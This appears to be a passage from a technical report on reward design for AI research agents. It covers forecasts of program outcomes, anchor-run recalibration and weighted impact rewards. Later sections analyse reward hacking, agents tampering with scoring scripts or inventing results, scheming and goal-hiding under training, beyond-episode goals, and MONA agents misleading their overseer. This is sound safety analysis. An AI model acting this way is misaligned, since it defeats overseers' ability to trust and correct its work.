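The last row may overstate how well MLE-World judges quality. Programs for the same task often score alike, so always guessing a typical score for the task came within 5% of the true score 55.2% of the time. A reward has to distinguish between those similar programs.

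MLE-World predicts what type of error a program will produce, if any, and its confidence score is the probability it assigns to that prediction. Predictions were more accurate when confidence was higher, so the agent can use the score to decide which programs to run. In the main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote four candidate programs at each step, and one of five selection rules chose among them using MLE-World's predictions. If the confidence was below a threshold, the agent ran the chosen program. Otherwise, it used the prediction as the result.

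The thresholds reflect how long a prediction takes to check. A program that crashes usually does so within seconds, so the agent can check a predicted crash quickly and get the exact error message. Successful runs take much longer, and the agent skips more of them. It skips every program that it expects to exceed the time limit and runs every program whose predicted score would be a new record. Only real runs count toward the final submission.

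Over 12 hours on each task, AIDE alone beat 45.4% of human entries on average. With MLE-World choosing what to run, the five rules averaged between 47.1% and 52.1%. Letting the agent skip runs when the prediction was confident cut execution time by a further 30% to 40%, and the averages were between 48.3% and 55.4%. In a separate test with one of the rules, skipping runs at random gave almost the same final quality but took 5.54 hours of execution per attempt, compared with 4.49 when skipping by confidence. Confidence therefore helped pick the right runs to skip, though some of the savings came from skipping alone.

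Ko and colleagues also tested which part of the prediction was useful. They had the agent write four programs at each of 153 points in recorded searches, then ran every program to compare how well different ways of choosing among them would have done.

| Way of choosing one of four programs | Human entries beaten | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| At random among those predicted to work | 16.4% | 41.9% |
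| Best predicted score among those | 17.1% | 42.5% |
| Best validation score after running all four | 19.8% | 47.1% |

Screening out predicted failures added 5.5 points, while ranking the remaining programs by predicted score added only 0.7, which could be due to chance. MLE-World was useful mainly because the agent's programs failed so often. In an earlier set of eight-hour searches, only 13% of the programs that AIDE ran finished without an error or a timeout. An agent that rarely writes broken code would gain less from this screening.

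The comparison with AIDE also leaves out the resources needed to produce MLE-World's training data, which came from about half a million earlier runs on the same tasks. AIDE started without this data. On 300 programs from three tasks that were absent from its training data, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3% for the printed text and 44.7% for the validation score. It was still more accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both, but slightly less accurate at predicting the type of error. Timeouts were the hardest outcome to predict, even on tasks MLE-World was trained on. In the main test, it recognized every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but only 62% of the programs that timed out or were interrupted.

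### Forecasting with a record of past experiments

Wang and colleagues put records of past experiments in the prompt instead of training a predictor on them. Their collection contains 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch and making a finished model run faster. For each new proposal, Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain over a fixed starting point, with or without the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured gains.

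| Setting | Records in the prompt | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Faster inference | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

In the first of these settings, records mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest of 13 models ranked proposals better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

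To test the forecasts under a limited budget, the researchers then had the forecaster choose three proposals from each pool of 16 and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best in the pool. For pretraining the 100-million-parameter model, the average shortfall was 0.0132 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error) for random choices, 0.0028 for forecasts without records and 0.0007 for forecasts with them. When the researchers retrained the unmodified model with different random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.0054. The advantage over random choice is therefore substantial, but the further gain from the records is smaller than the noise in a single run.

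In a longer test, 16 new proposals arrived in each of eight rounds, and the forecaster could select three per round. The best gain after 24 selections was 15.8% higher when the forecaster began with 244 records from the same setting than when it began with none. Running those 244 experiments took about ten times as much work as running the 24 selected ones, so it isn't worth doing only to improve the next 24 selections. The records are valuable to a team that already has them, or to a trainer who will score thousands of proposals.

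Records from other pretraining setups can also help. With 244 records from four other setups, the gain in the longer test was 11.6% higher than with no records. But a change that works in one setup can fail in another. One proposal modified Muon, an optimization method, in a setup that already used Muon. A simple statistical predictor that copied the results of similar experiments in other setups predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but the score got worse by 0.036. Opus 5, given no records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. In Marin, one of the five target setups, adding records from other setups made Opus 5's selections slightly worse.

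### Ordering the queue

These results support using forecasts to decide which experiments to run first. A poor forecast then wastes some runs or causes a delay, but the real results still determine which idea is judged best. Forecasts can also screen out code that is likely to crash, if the predictor has seen similar tasks.

Opus 5.5's forecasts are not accurate enough to replace experiments. Assuming normally distributed errors, when it predicts an improvement of 1σ, there is still about a 13% chance that the idea lowers the score. When it predicts that one idea will beat another by 0.25σ, it is right only about 58% of the time. A paper cannot report such a forecast as a finding, and a GRPO group of similar proposals would get advantages that are mostly noise. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that forecasts can help set priorities but cannot yet replace experiments. Their tasks were small,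 and nobody has shown similar accuracy for large training runs, where skipping an experiment would save the most.

These limits may shrink, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that, on their research tasks, models had already closed half the gap between repeating the last score and the best forecast that noise allows. But an agent in training keeps changing the kind of idea it proposes, so a predictor may be less accurate on new ideas than it was on earlier ones. Trainers can check for this by saving each forecast and comparing it with the actual result whenever they run the experiment.

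If only the top-ranked ideas are run, the trainer will never learn about good ideas that the predictor rejected. Ko and colleagues' best rule without skipping gave extra credit to candidates with uncertain predictions. In a test on one stage of the search, the share of human entries beaten was 45.4% with this bonus and 38.6% without it. A simpler safeguard is to run a few randomly chosen candidates each day. If the forecasts are used as training rewards, these runs can also serve as anchor runs that correct the predictor's errors.

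## Combining measured results with predictions

A trainer who can run some experiments, but not one for every rollout, can combine measured results with predictions in several ways. The trainer can use real runs to correct a result predictor, or use predictions to choose which ideas to run. If the prediction is about importance, the trainer can count it toward the reward only when a run supports the agent's report, or add it to the measured score with some weight. These are all hybrid rewards, since both run results and predictions affect what the agent learns.

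### Correcting predictions with anchor runs

In World Model RL (WMRL), a method from Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), the agent trains mostly on predicted results. A small share of its rollouts are executed as "anchor runs", and their measured results are used to correct the predictor. The predictor is a copy of the untrained agent that takes the task and the agent's program as input and outputs a predicted result, including the score. Because the copy has no knowledge that the agent lacked at the start, gains from training cannot come from imitating a stronger model.

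Noise in the predictor makes single updates less accurate, but it has no consistent direction, and smaller update steps reduce its effect. Bias pushes updates in the same direction every time. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the agent ends up from the best possible score. The bound includes a term proportional to $B^2$, where $B$ is the largest bias on any rollout, and neither longer training nor smaller steps shrink that term. WMRL therefore corrects bias and noise separately.

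In each training step, the agent makes eight rollouts on each of eight tasks. The predictor scores all 64, and at least one of the eight groups also gets real runs. Those anchor groups supply pairs of predicted and measured scores, $(\hat r_j, r_j)$, and WMRL fits a function to all the pairs collected so far:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_j \left(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\right)^2$$

Here $f$ can be any function that never decreases. WMRL then replaces each predicted score $\hat r$ with $\hat f(\hat r)$ before it computes advantages. It uses the predictions unchanged until it has 200 pairs, which takes 25 steps at one anchor group per step. After that, it refits the function after every 64 new pairs, because the agent writes different programs as it learns.

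The next table applies this recalibration to the four proposals from the first section, fitting the function to those four pairs alone.

| Proposal | Measured | Predicted | Recalibrated | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +1.10 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 | −1.46 | −0.58 |
| D (crashed) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | +0.73 | −0.58 |

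The predictor scored D above B and C, and the function cannot decrease, so the closest fit gives all three their average. Training no longer reinforces the crash, but it now discourages B, which beat the original algorithm, as strongly as it discourages D. With hundreds of pairs from many tasks, one crash would barely change the function. Even then, recalibration can change the gaps between predicted scores or make scores equal, but it cannot reverse their order. The proof that the bias shrinks assumes that the bias depends only on the true score and preserves the order of true scores. A predictor that overrates a particular kind of program, such as long ones, violates that assumption.

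### How much the anchor groups count

WMRL's second correction deals with the noise. Even with perfect scores, a group of eight rollouts gives only a rough estimate of how the parameters should change. Let $V_E$ be the variance of that estimate. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the predicted scores raises it to

$$V_{WM} = (1 + c\,\sigma^2)\,V_E$$

where $c$ is a constant. The combination with the least variance weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so an anchor group should count $V_{WM}/V_E$ times as much as a group with predicted scores. WMRL estimates this ratio as

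$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta^2_{\text{cal}}}$$

Here $\hat\eta^2$ is the average squared difference between recalibrated and measured scores on recent anchor runs, relative to how much measured scores vary within a group. The denominator is the same quantity, recorded once at the end of a warm-up period. If $n_E$ of the groups are anchors and $n_{WM}$ have only predicted scores, the anchors carry this share of the update's total weight:

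$$\frac{\rho\,n_E}{\rho\,n_E + n_{WM}}$$

If 10 of 100 groups are anchor groups, their share is 20/110, or 18%, when the error is at its warm-up level. If the squared error grows fivefold, $\rho$ rises to 6 and the share to 60/150, or 40%. In the training runs, however, Yang and colleagues capped $\rho$ at 4 so that a brief spike in the error would not make a few groups dominate.

| Squared error, relative to warm-up | Weight by the formula | Anchors' share | Share with the cap |
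|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 4 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 6 | 40% | 31% |
| 20 | 21 | 70% | 31% |

The weighting is meant as a safeguard. If nobody could predict a task's outcome from the code, training would rely on the anchors alone and revert to ordinary GRPO. The cap on $\rho$ makes this safeguard only partial, because a useless predictor's outputs would still receive 69% of the weight in this example. If $\rho$ stays at its cap, the trainer should execute more of the rollouts.

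The formula also sets $\rho$ to 2 at the end of warm-up, regardless of the predictor's accuracy at that point. In one run, Yang and colleagues measured $c$ at 0.96, which implies a squared error about as large as the variation among the measured scores in a group. Guessing the group's average score for every rollout would be roughly as inaccurate. Some of that error may be harmless because it is the same for every rollout in the group. The exact weight doesn't matter much, because a 50% error in $\rho$ raises the variance of the combined update by only about 6%.

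### Results on MLE-Dojo

MLE-Dojo is a collection of Kaggle competitions that includes those in MLE-bench and grades an agent's submissions while the agent works. Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 45 of its smaller competitions. They tested them on 14 others and on 60 tasks from DSBench, a data-science benchmark that shares no tasks with the training set. Scores are the percentage of human entries the agent beat, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

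| Training | GPU-hours, 4B | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, MLE-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | 9.6 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Both, uncorrected | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| Both, anchor weighting only | – | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 |
| Both, recalibration only | – | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 |
| WMRL, with both corrections | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

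On MLE-Dojo, mixing real runs into the predictions without correction improved the 4B agent by only 0.6 points over predictions alone. With both corrections, recalibration and weighting, the improvement was 3.5 points and used 17 more GPU-hours. Recalibration helped more than weighting in every column, as the theory suggests, because the harm from bias persists.

WMRL's advantage over training on real runs alone, with less than a third of the resources, is harder to explain, because the theory implies only that it approaches the same optimum. With 14 test competitions, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance, but the 9B agent gained 2.8 points and both agents also did better on DSBench. The safer conclusion is that WMRL used fewer resources with no visible loss in performance. The agents were small and weak, and the training tasks were chosen to fit in a sandbox, with 20 minutes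 allowed for each run. It is unclear whether the same predictor and share of anchors would work for a strong agent running day-long experiments.

Anchor runs are useful only if they represent the rollouts that have no real score, so a trainer should pick them at random.

### Using predictions to choose what to run

Some systems use predictions only to select which ideas to test, then judge those ideas by their real results. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu et al., 2025) applied this design to three problems: identifying which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail, speeding up text generation by language models, and detecting AI-written text. For each problem, the system started from a recent published method and tried to improve on it.

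A language model reads the records of earlier ideas and results and gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100: utility $v_u$, quality $v_q$ and exploration value $v_e$. The system then runs the idea with the highest total:

$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

All three weights were 1. An idea with scores of 80, 70 and 20 (170 in total) would therefore lose to a less promising but more unusual idea with scores of 55, 60 and 75 (190 in total).

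Weng and colleagues call this an upper confidence bound, after a standard rule for choosing between options with uncertain rewards. In that rule, an option's exploration bonus depends on how often it has been tried. *Idea Search* (2026) uses such a bonus. If the total number of trials is held fixed, the bonus falls to a third of its initial size after an idea's first eight implementations. DeepScientist's bonus, however, is a rating from a model, so it can stay high for a type of idea that keeps failing, unless the rating reflects those failures.

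The system proposed about 5,000 ideas and ran about 1,100 of them. Of these, 21 improved on prior work, which is 1.9% of the ideas it ran and 0.4% of those it proposed. The project cost about $100,000, or nearly $5,000 per improvement. A test of 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three problems had a success rate of effectively zero. At a rate of 1.9%, about six of those 300 should have succeeded, so the system's selection of ideas very probably helped. But even if none of the 300 succeeded, the true rate among all proposed ideas could be as high as 1%. That would mean about 50 good ideas among the 5,000, more than twice as many as the system found.

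Better selection would not have fixed most of the failures. Experts examined 300 failed runs and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. Most of the rest ran properly but brought no improvement.

A filter can also look accurate while doing no better than random rejection. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on machine-learning conference reviews and used it to reject ideas before running them. On a problem about packing circles into a square, it rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 would have failed to run and 43 were viable, which the researchers count as 71.5% accuracy. But they also report that only 28.9% of the ideas they ran on this problem executed successfully. If so, accepted ideas also failed about 71% of the time, and rejecting ideas at random would have given much the same result. The model might still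 have picked out ideas that score better once they run, but this test doesn't measure that.

A selector can save time, but a poor one can be worse than none. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a selector on 5,000 pairs of programs that earlier agents had run. In two of the three agents they tested, the selector replaced every run during the search, and the agent executed only its final submission. Tasks finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average, with final scores about the same or better. A less accurate selector, right on only 56% of pairs, lowered the final scores of all three agents because nothing corrected its mistakes until the end.

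Lee and colleagues also point out that the program most likely to win isn't always the best choice. Suppose one program always scores 0.60, and another has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 and otherwise scores 0. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. As with the risky idea in the earlier example, choosing it makes sense only for an agent that can run several programs and keep the best.

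Agents can guard against wrong predictions by also running some ideas with low predicted scores. In one case from *AIM* (2026), a system for managing ideas, an agent selecting training data for a language model tried one idea it had ranked high and one it had ranked low. The high-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the low-ranked one matched the best score so far, 0.377. This is only one case, but it shows that running a low-ranked idea can reveal an error in the ranking.

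DeepScientist learns by adding results to its records, which leaves the models' parameters unchanged. A trainer who updates the parameters also has to decide what reward to give ideas that were never run. Giving them 0 would be a serious mistake. Suppose a selector runs 4 of 16 proposals, which score 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.30, and the other 12 get 0. The proposal that scored 0.30 would have an advantage of +0.99, even if it made the code worse than the original, which scores 0.48. Training would mostly teach the agent to propose ideas that the selector will choose, with the usual risk of overoptimization. It is safer to compare the four real results with one another and leave the other proposals out of the update. Alternatively, the trainer can give those proposals recalibrated predictions, as WMRL does.

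### Paying for impact only when a run supports the claim

Recalibration and selection both serve the measured result. A trainer who also wants to reward important work needs an impact reward, and has to stop the agent from earning it with invented findings. One solution is a gate, which pays the predicted impact $p$ only if a run meets some condition:

$$R = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the run meets the condition} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

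The condition could be that the result beats the baseline, or that the agent's report matches the results of rerunning the code. A negative result fails the first condition but can meet the second if the agent reports it accurately.

Suppose an agent tests a widely used method for filtering training data. It trains eight models with the filter, which average 47.9% accuracy, and eight without it, which average 48.0%. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the filter's effect runs from about −1.1 to +0.9 points. The agent reports that the filter helps at most slightly. This negative result is sound, and it is useful because other teams could stop putting effort into the filter. The table compares it with other outcomes, assuming for simplicity that the impact predictor gives every report a score of 0.7.

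| What the agent did | Reward if a gain is required | Reward if a match is required |
|---|---|---|
| Found a gain and reported it accurately | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Found no gain and said so | 0 | 0.7 |
| Found no gain but claimed one | 0 | 0 |
| Found a small gain and exaggerated it | 0.7 | 0 |

If the reward requires a gain, a sound negative result earns the same reward as a false claim, so the agent learns to avoid questions whose answer may be no. The requirement also rewards exaggeration, and a real predictor would probably give an exaggerated report a higher score than an accurate one. Gains can also be rare. If 1.9% of ideas succeed, as in DeepScientist, about 86% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

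Requiring a match avoids these problems but creates an easy way to earn rewards. The agent can pick an important question, run a careless experiment and accurately report that it found no effect. A program with a bug often shows no improvement, and a rerun will reproduce that result. The trainer therefore has to check that the experiment could have found an effect. It could require the agent to show that its setup detects a method already known to work, and to repeat the experiment often enough to rule out an effect of a stated size. The impact predictor may also undervalue negative results if its training data contained few of them.

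DeepScientist applies both conditions to its workflow rather than to a training reward. Only an idea that beats the baseline gets further experiments and a written paper. When the coding agent reports that it has finished, the system reruns the main script. Weng and colleagues added this check because about half of the first attempts had not run to completion. In finance, *AgonAlpha* (2026) similarly checks whether the results reported for a trading signal match the evaluation records.

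Requiring a report's results to match a rerun would have caught the face-recognition model MAViT, whose abstract claimed top results although nobody had built it. With this requirement, the predictor can also read the reported results, since the rerun has confirmed them. But an accurate report passes whether it shows a large gain or none. To reward both the size of a gain and the importance of the question, a trainer has to combine them into one number.

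### Adding weighted scores

The obvious way to do that is a weighted sum of the measured score $r$ and the predicted impact $p$:

$$R = w_r\,r + w_p\,p$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the measured result seems to dominate. But GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so a term matters only as far as it varies there. Its contribution depends on the weight times the spread, meaning the standard deviation within the group. If the measured scores have a spread of 0.01 and the predicted impacts a spread of 0.3, the contributions are

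$$0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$$

The impact term contributes more than three times as much as the measured result. For example, a proposal with a measured accuracy of 0.50 and a predicted impact of 0.4 gets a total of 0.490, while one with a lower accuracy of 0.48 but a predicted impact of 0.7 gets a higher total of 0.502.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. In the example, the correlation is 0.96 for predicted impact and 0.29 for the measured result.

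They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, so it dominated. In one example, the trained model wrote simple English instead of Japanese, and the readability formula scored it 0.99 out of 1. A language model rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

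Their solution is to compute a separate advantage for each reward, by subtracting the reward's group average and dividing by its spread, and then add the advantages. With this change, the same model won 68.8% of the comparisons. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same approach and finds that it also preserves more distinctions between rollouts. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the separate advantages, the measured result contributes nine times as much as the predicted impact.

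This remedy can backfire when the measured scores differ only by chance. If the spread of 0.01 comes entirely from random seeds, dividing by it makes seed noise the largest part of the reward. A trainer can avoid this by measuring how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same code and never dividing by less than that.

The balance between the terms can also shift during training even if the weights stay fixed. As an agent improves, its measured scores tend to cluster near the maximum, so predicted impact accounts for most of the differences in total reward. *Venture* (2026), a paper on training robots, shows how sensitive the balance can be. Its novelty bonus was meant to be worth a tenth of the reward for one success, but over the next four rounds its projected value settled at 0.04 to 0.05 times that reward. When the running statistics behind the bonus started from different values,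 the bonus averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success.

Published weights are hard to interpret on their own. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), which trains an agent for scientific tasks, gives 0.9 for a correct result after execution and 0.1 for following the required format. If all eight rollouts in a group fail the task, the format term determines the whole update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example reward for a research agent that weights quality at 0.30, correctness at 0.30, novelty at 0.15, efficiency at 0.15 and format at 0.10. If every rollout is correct and well formatted, the correctness and format terms don't affect the update, and quality and novelty make up three quarters of the remaining weight. Neither reward includes a forecast of scientific impact.

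Penalties can cancel in the same way. The idea generator trained by Gu and colleagues loses up to one point for presenting expected outcomes as established results, but GRPO standardizes the combined reward over eight ideas for the same request. If all eight contain invented results and lose 0.75, the penalty has no effect, and the other reward terms still reinforce some of those ideas. A gate also fails to discourage false reports when every rollout fails it, but the agent then learns nothing from the group, so none of the false reports are reinforced.

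Adding a secondary reward can also make the agent worse at its main task. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward for mathematics lowered performance. The paper's method instead trains separate models to explore and measures novelty only among correct answers, so correctness works much like a gate. This method averaged 48.9% accuracy on five test sets, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training with four times as many steps.

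### When calibration can set the weights

WMRL calculates its weights from measured errors. A similar formula could set the weight on predicted impact only if the measured result and the predicted impact estimated the same quantity. For example, a run and a forecast can both estimate a program's accuracy. Suppose the run gives 50% with a standard error of 1 point, and an unbiased forecast gives 45% with a standard error of 2 points. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined estimate of 49%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. These are the right weights for estimating the program's accuracy, however much someone values accuracy.

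If the forecast is instead that a paper about the program will earn 45 citations, the difference between 50% and 45 citations is not an error in either number, because both could be exactly right. A trainer could still fit WMRL's recalibration function to pairs of predicted impact and measured gain, but the output would be an estimate of the gain. Recalibration would remove everything about the impact forecast that doesn't help predict the benchmark score, including the importance of the question, which was the reason for adding the forecast.

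In practice, originality and measured improvement are weak evidence of each other. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) examines 92 attempts at machine-learning tasks that ranked in the top fifth for novelty but the bottom fifth for improvement in results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyzes 252 of the best solutions from research agents and finds that they mostly combine established techniques. When agents departed from those techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the evaluation than found a new method that worked.

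The right weights for measured gain and predicted impact depend on how scientific value is defined. Both signals could be seen as estimates of a single quantity, the true scientific value of the work. Weng and colleagues write their problem this way, with a function that gives each method's scientific value, though their experiments measure performance on a chosen benchmark. If a trainer had a record of the true value of many past projects, they could use regression to find the weights that best reproduce it. But citations after ten years, expert ratings and money saved by users would each give different weights, and collecting more data on them would not settle which one a developer ought to care about.

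Weighing a benchmark gain against importance is therefore a choice of values. A developer can at least make the choice openly, by stating how much gain they would give up for more importance. Suppose they consider these two projects equally good:

- a gain of 3 points on a question with an importance of 0.4
- a gain of 1 point on a question with an importance of 0.6

They would then give up 2 points of gain for 0.2 of importance, so $\lambda$ is 10 in a reward of the form gain + $\lambda$ × importance. A developer who needs a working product this month might choose 2, and a foundation that funds basic research might choose 50, without either being wrong about the evidence.

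Dividing each term by its own spread within each group would undo this choice. If gains vary by 1 point in one group and by 5 points in another, while importance varies equally in both, a point of gain would count five times as much in the first group. A developer who has chosen an exchange rate between the terms should add them in fixed units and let GRPO standardize only the total. Standardizing the terms separately suits a developer who has no such rate and only wants to keep either term from having almost no effect on the total.

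Calibration still matters within each term. In the earlier example of a predictor that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, only a third of a predicted difference in importance is real on average, so a predicted difference of 0.3 should count as 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 10, that difference would be worth 1 point of gain instead of 3. This correction has to be estimated from later outcomes or expert judgments, because anchor runs can measure gain but not importance.

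## How each reward bears on an agent's long-term goals

A trainer who has data on later outcomes, such as citation counts, could use them as the reward rather than only to correct a predictor. An agent could then raise its reward by influencing events after the research was finished. When the score becomes final largely determines whether a reward gives an agent a reason to influence later events.

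### When the score becomes final

Rewards based on measured accuracy, predicted citations, and actual citations reinforce different actions. Suppose an agent finishes a project on March 1, 2026. That day, a script could run the agent's code and measure the accuracy, or an impact predictor could forecast 45 citations from the agent's report. The trainer could also wait until March 1, 2027 and count the citations.

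| Action during the rollout | Run score, final in 2026 | Impact forecast, final in 2026 | Citation count, final in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the method | Raises it | Raises it if the report makes the improvement clear | Raises it if other researchers use the method |
| Describing the same method more persuasively | No effect | May raise it | May raise it |
| Tampering with the scoring script | Raises it unless someone prevents it | May raise it if the report includes the false result | May raise it until someone finds out |
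| Emailing researchers to ask for citations | No effect | No effect unless the predictor reads about the emails | Raises it if they agree |

Only the citation-count reward depends on whether the emails work. If the agent stayed active for the whole year and the trainer treated that year as one rollout, training could also reinforce the agent's actions in the following months, such as promoting its paper or discouraging work on rival methods.

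A run score can still change after the agent submits its code. If the code trains a model for ten hours, anything it does during that time can affect the score. But this period is short, and nothing that happens after the script reads the result affects the score.

### Goals beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action during which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after July 1. A beyond-episode goal concerns consequences after the incentivized episode ends.

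For the project above, the incentivized episode ends in March 2026 if the reward is a run score or a forecast, and in March 2027 if it is a citation count. A model can still acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to pursue coins within that time or over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. The longer-term goal is concerning because it can lead to scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later.

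The incentivized episode may also be longer than what the developer calls an episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. Some Q-learning agents learned to give the 10 points almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

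GRPO should teach the agent to take the point if all the rollouts in a group start from the same day. Suppose the agent takes the point in two of four rollouts and gives in the other two. If the previous day's agent gave, every rollout inherits 10 points and the rewards are 11, 11, 10 and 10. If it didn't, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 either way, because the inherited points cancel out.

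The same reasoning applies if a trainer retrains an impact predictor every year on new citations, including citations to the agent's own papers. The agent could give up some reward now to popularize a topic that next year's predictor will then favor, but GRPO would not reinforce that sacrifice. If the trainer also kept whichever version of the agent had earned the most citations, though, that choice would favor versions that make such sacrifices. Carlsmith expects outer rounds of selection like this to have much less influence than the training updates themselves.

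### What a forecast rewards

The main argument for a forecast is that it gives the agent no reward for changing the later outcome. Let $I$ be the later impact of a rollout $\tau$, and let $o(\tau)$ be the part of the rollout that the predictor reads. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{observed}} = I \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{forecast}} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[I \mid o(\tau)\right]$$

where $q$ is the probability distribution that the predictor assigns to later impact. Once the predictor has produced its number, nothing that happens in the world can change it.

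This protection weakens as the predictor improves and reads more of the rollout. If it read the whole rollout and its probabilities were correct, its forecast would equal the average impact of rollouts like that one, so rewarding the forecast would push the agent in the same direction, on average, as rewarding actual impact. An agent that had emailed a thousand researchers would earn extra reward immediately, because the predictor would expect some of them to cite the paper. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a supervisor who can perfectly predict how many coins an action will lead to. A trainer can keep much of the protection by showing the predictor only the research idea, without any plans for promoting it.

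The main argument against using a forecast as the reward is that the agent practices working out which ideas will matter years from now and presenting them so that the predictor agrees, if necessary by inventing results. Carlsmith discusses a similar case where a company rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-run profits. The model might learn to care about long-run profits, which is a beyond-episode goal, or it might learn to optimize the company's assessments. An agent trained on impact forecasts could likewise come to care about its later influence or become good at persuading the predictor.

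Short-term assessments also make it harder to control which long-term goal a model learns. A supervisor might see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not that it will harm other people. A reward based on what had happened after three years could account for the harm. An impact predictor has the same weakness as other short-term assessments. An agent whose goal is to produce useful ideas and one whose goal is to gain influence by any means may propose the same ideas during training and get the same scores.

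Training may work against beyond-episode goals. If a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging people to solve it within the next century, it will get a low reward. Developers can also deliberately offer a model chances to give up present reward for a long-term goal, and penalize it for taking them. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that understands this may turn down these chances to hide its goal. But goals don't naturally come with time limits, so a model that wants a problem solved may still want it solved after its five minutes are up.

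Carlsmith concludes that training models for long-term results, whether through long episodes or short-term assessments, makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. Carlsmith bases this on an argument about how models might generalize rather than on experiments, and calls for more evidence on how models trained to seek reward behave in new situations.

Experiments so far address only parts of the question. A reward doesn't determine a single goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The paper introduces a method for measuring whether a model pursues reward itself.

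*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes conflicting evidence on whether reward gaming leads to wider misbehavior. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to game real coding tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open-weight models, which gamed the tasks consistently but showed the wider misbehavior less consistently. Both experiments used coding tasks, so they are evidence about execution rewards. They don't show whether practice in forecasting distant effects gives a model long-term goals.

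### MONA: foresight instead of outcomes

A method from Google DeepMind called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, deliberately replaces observed outcomes with an overseer's foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward gaming, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would be enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow:

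$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an approval score, $r^A$:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves future prospects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval score, for example by misleading the overseer.

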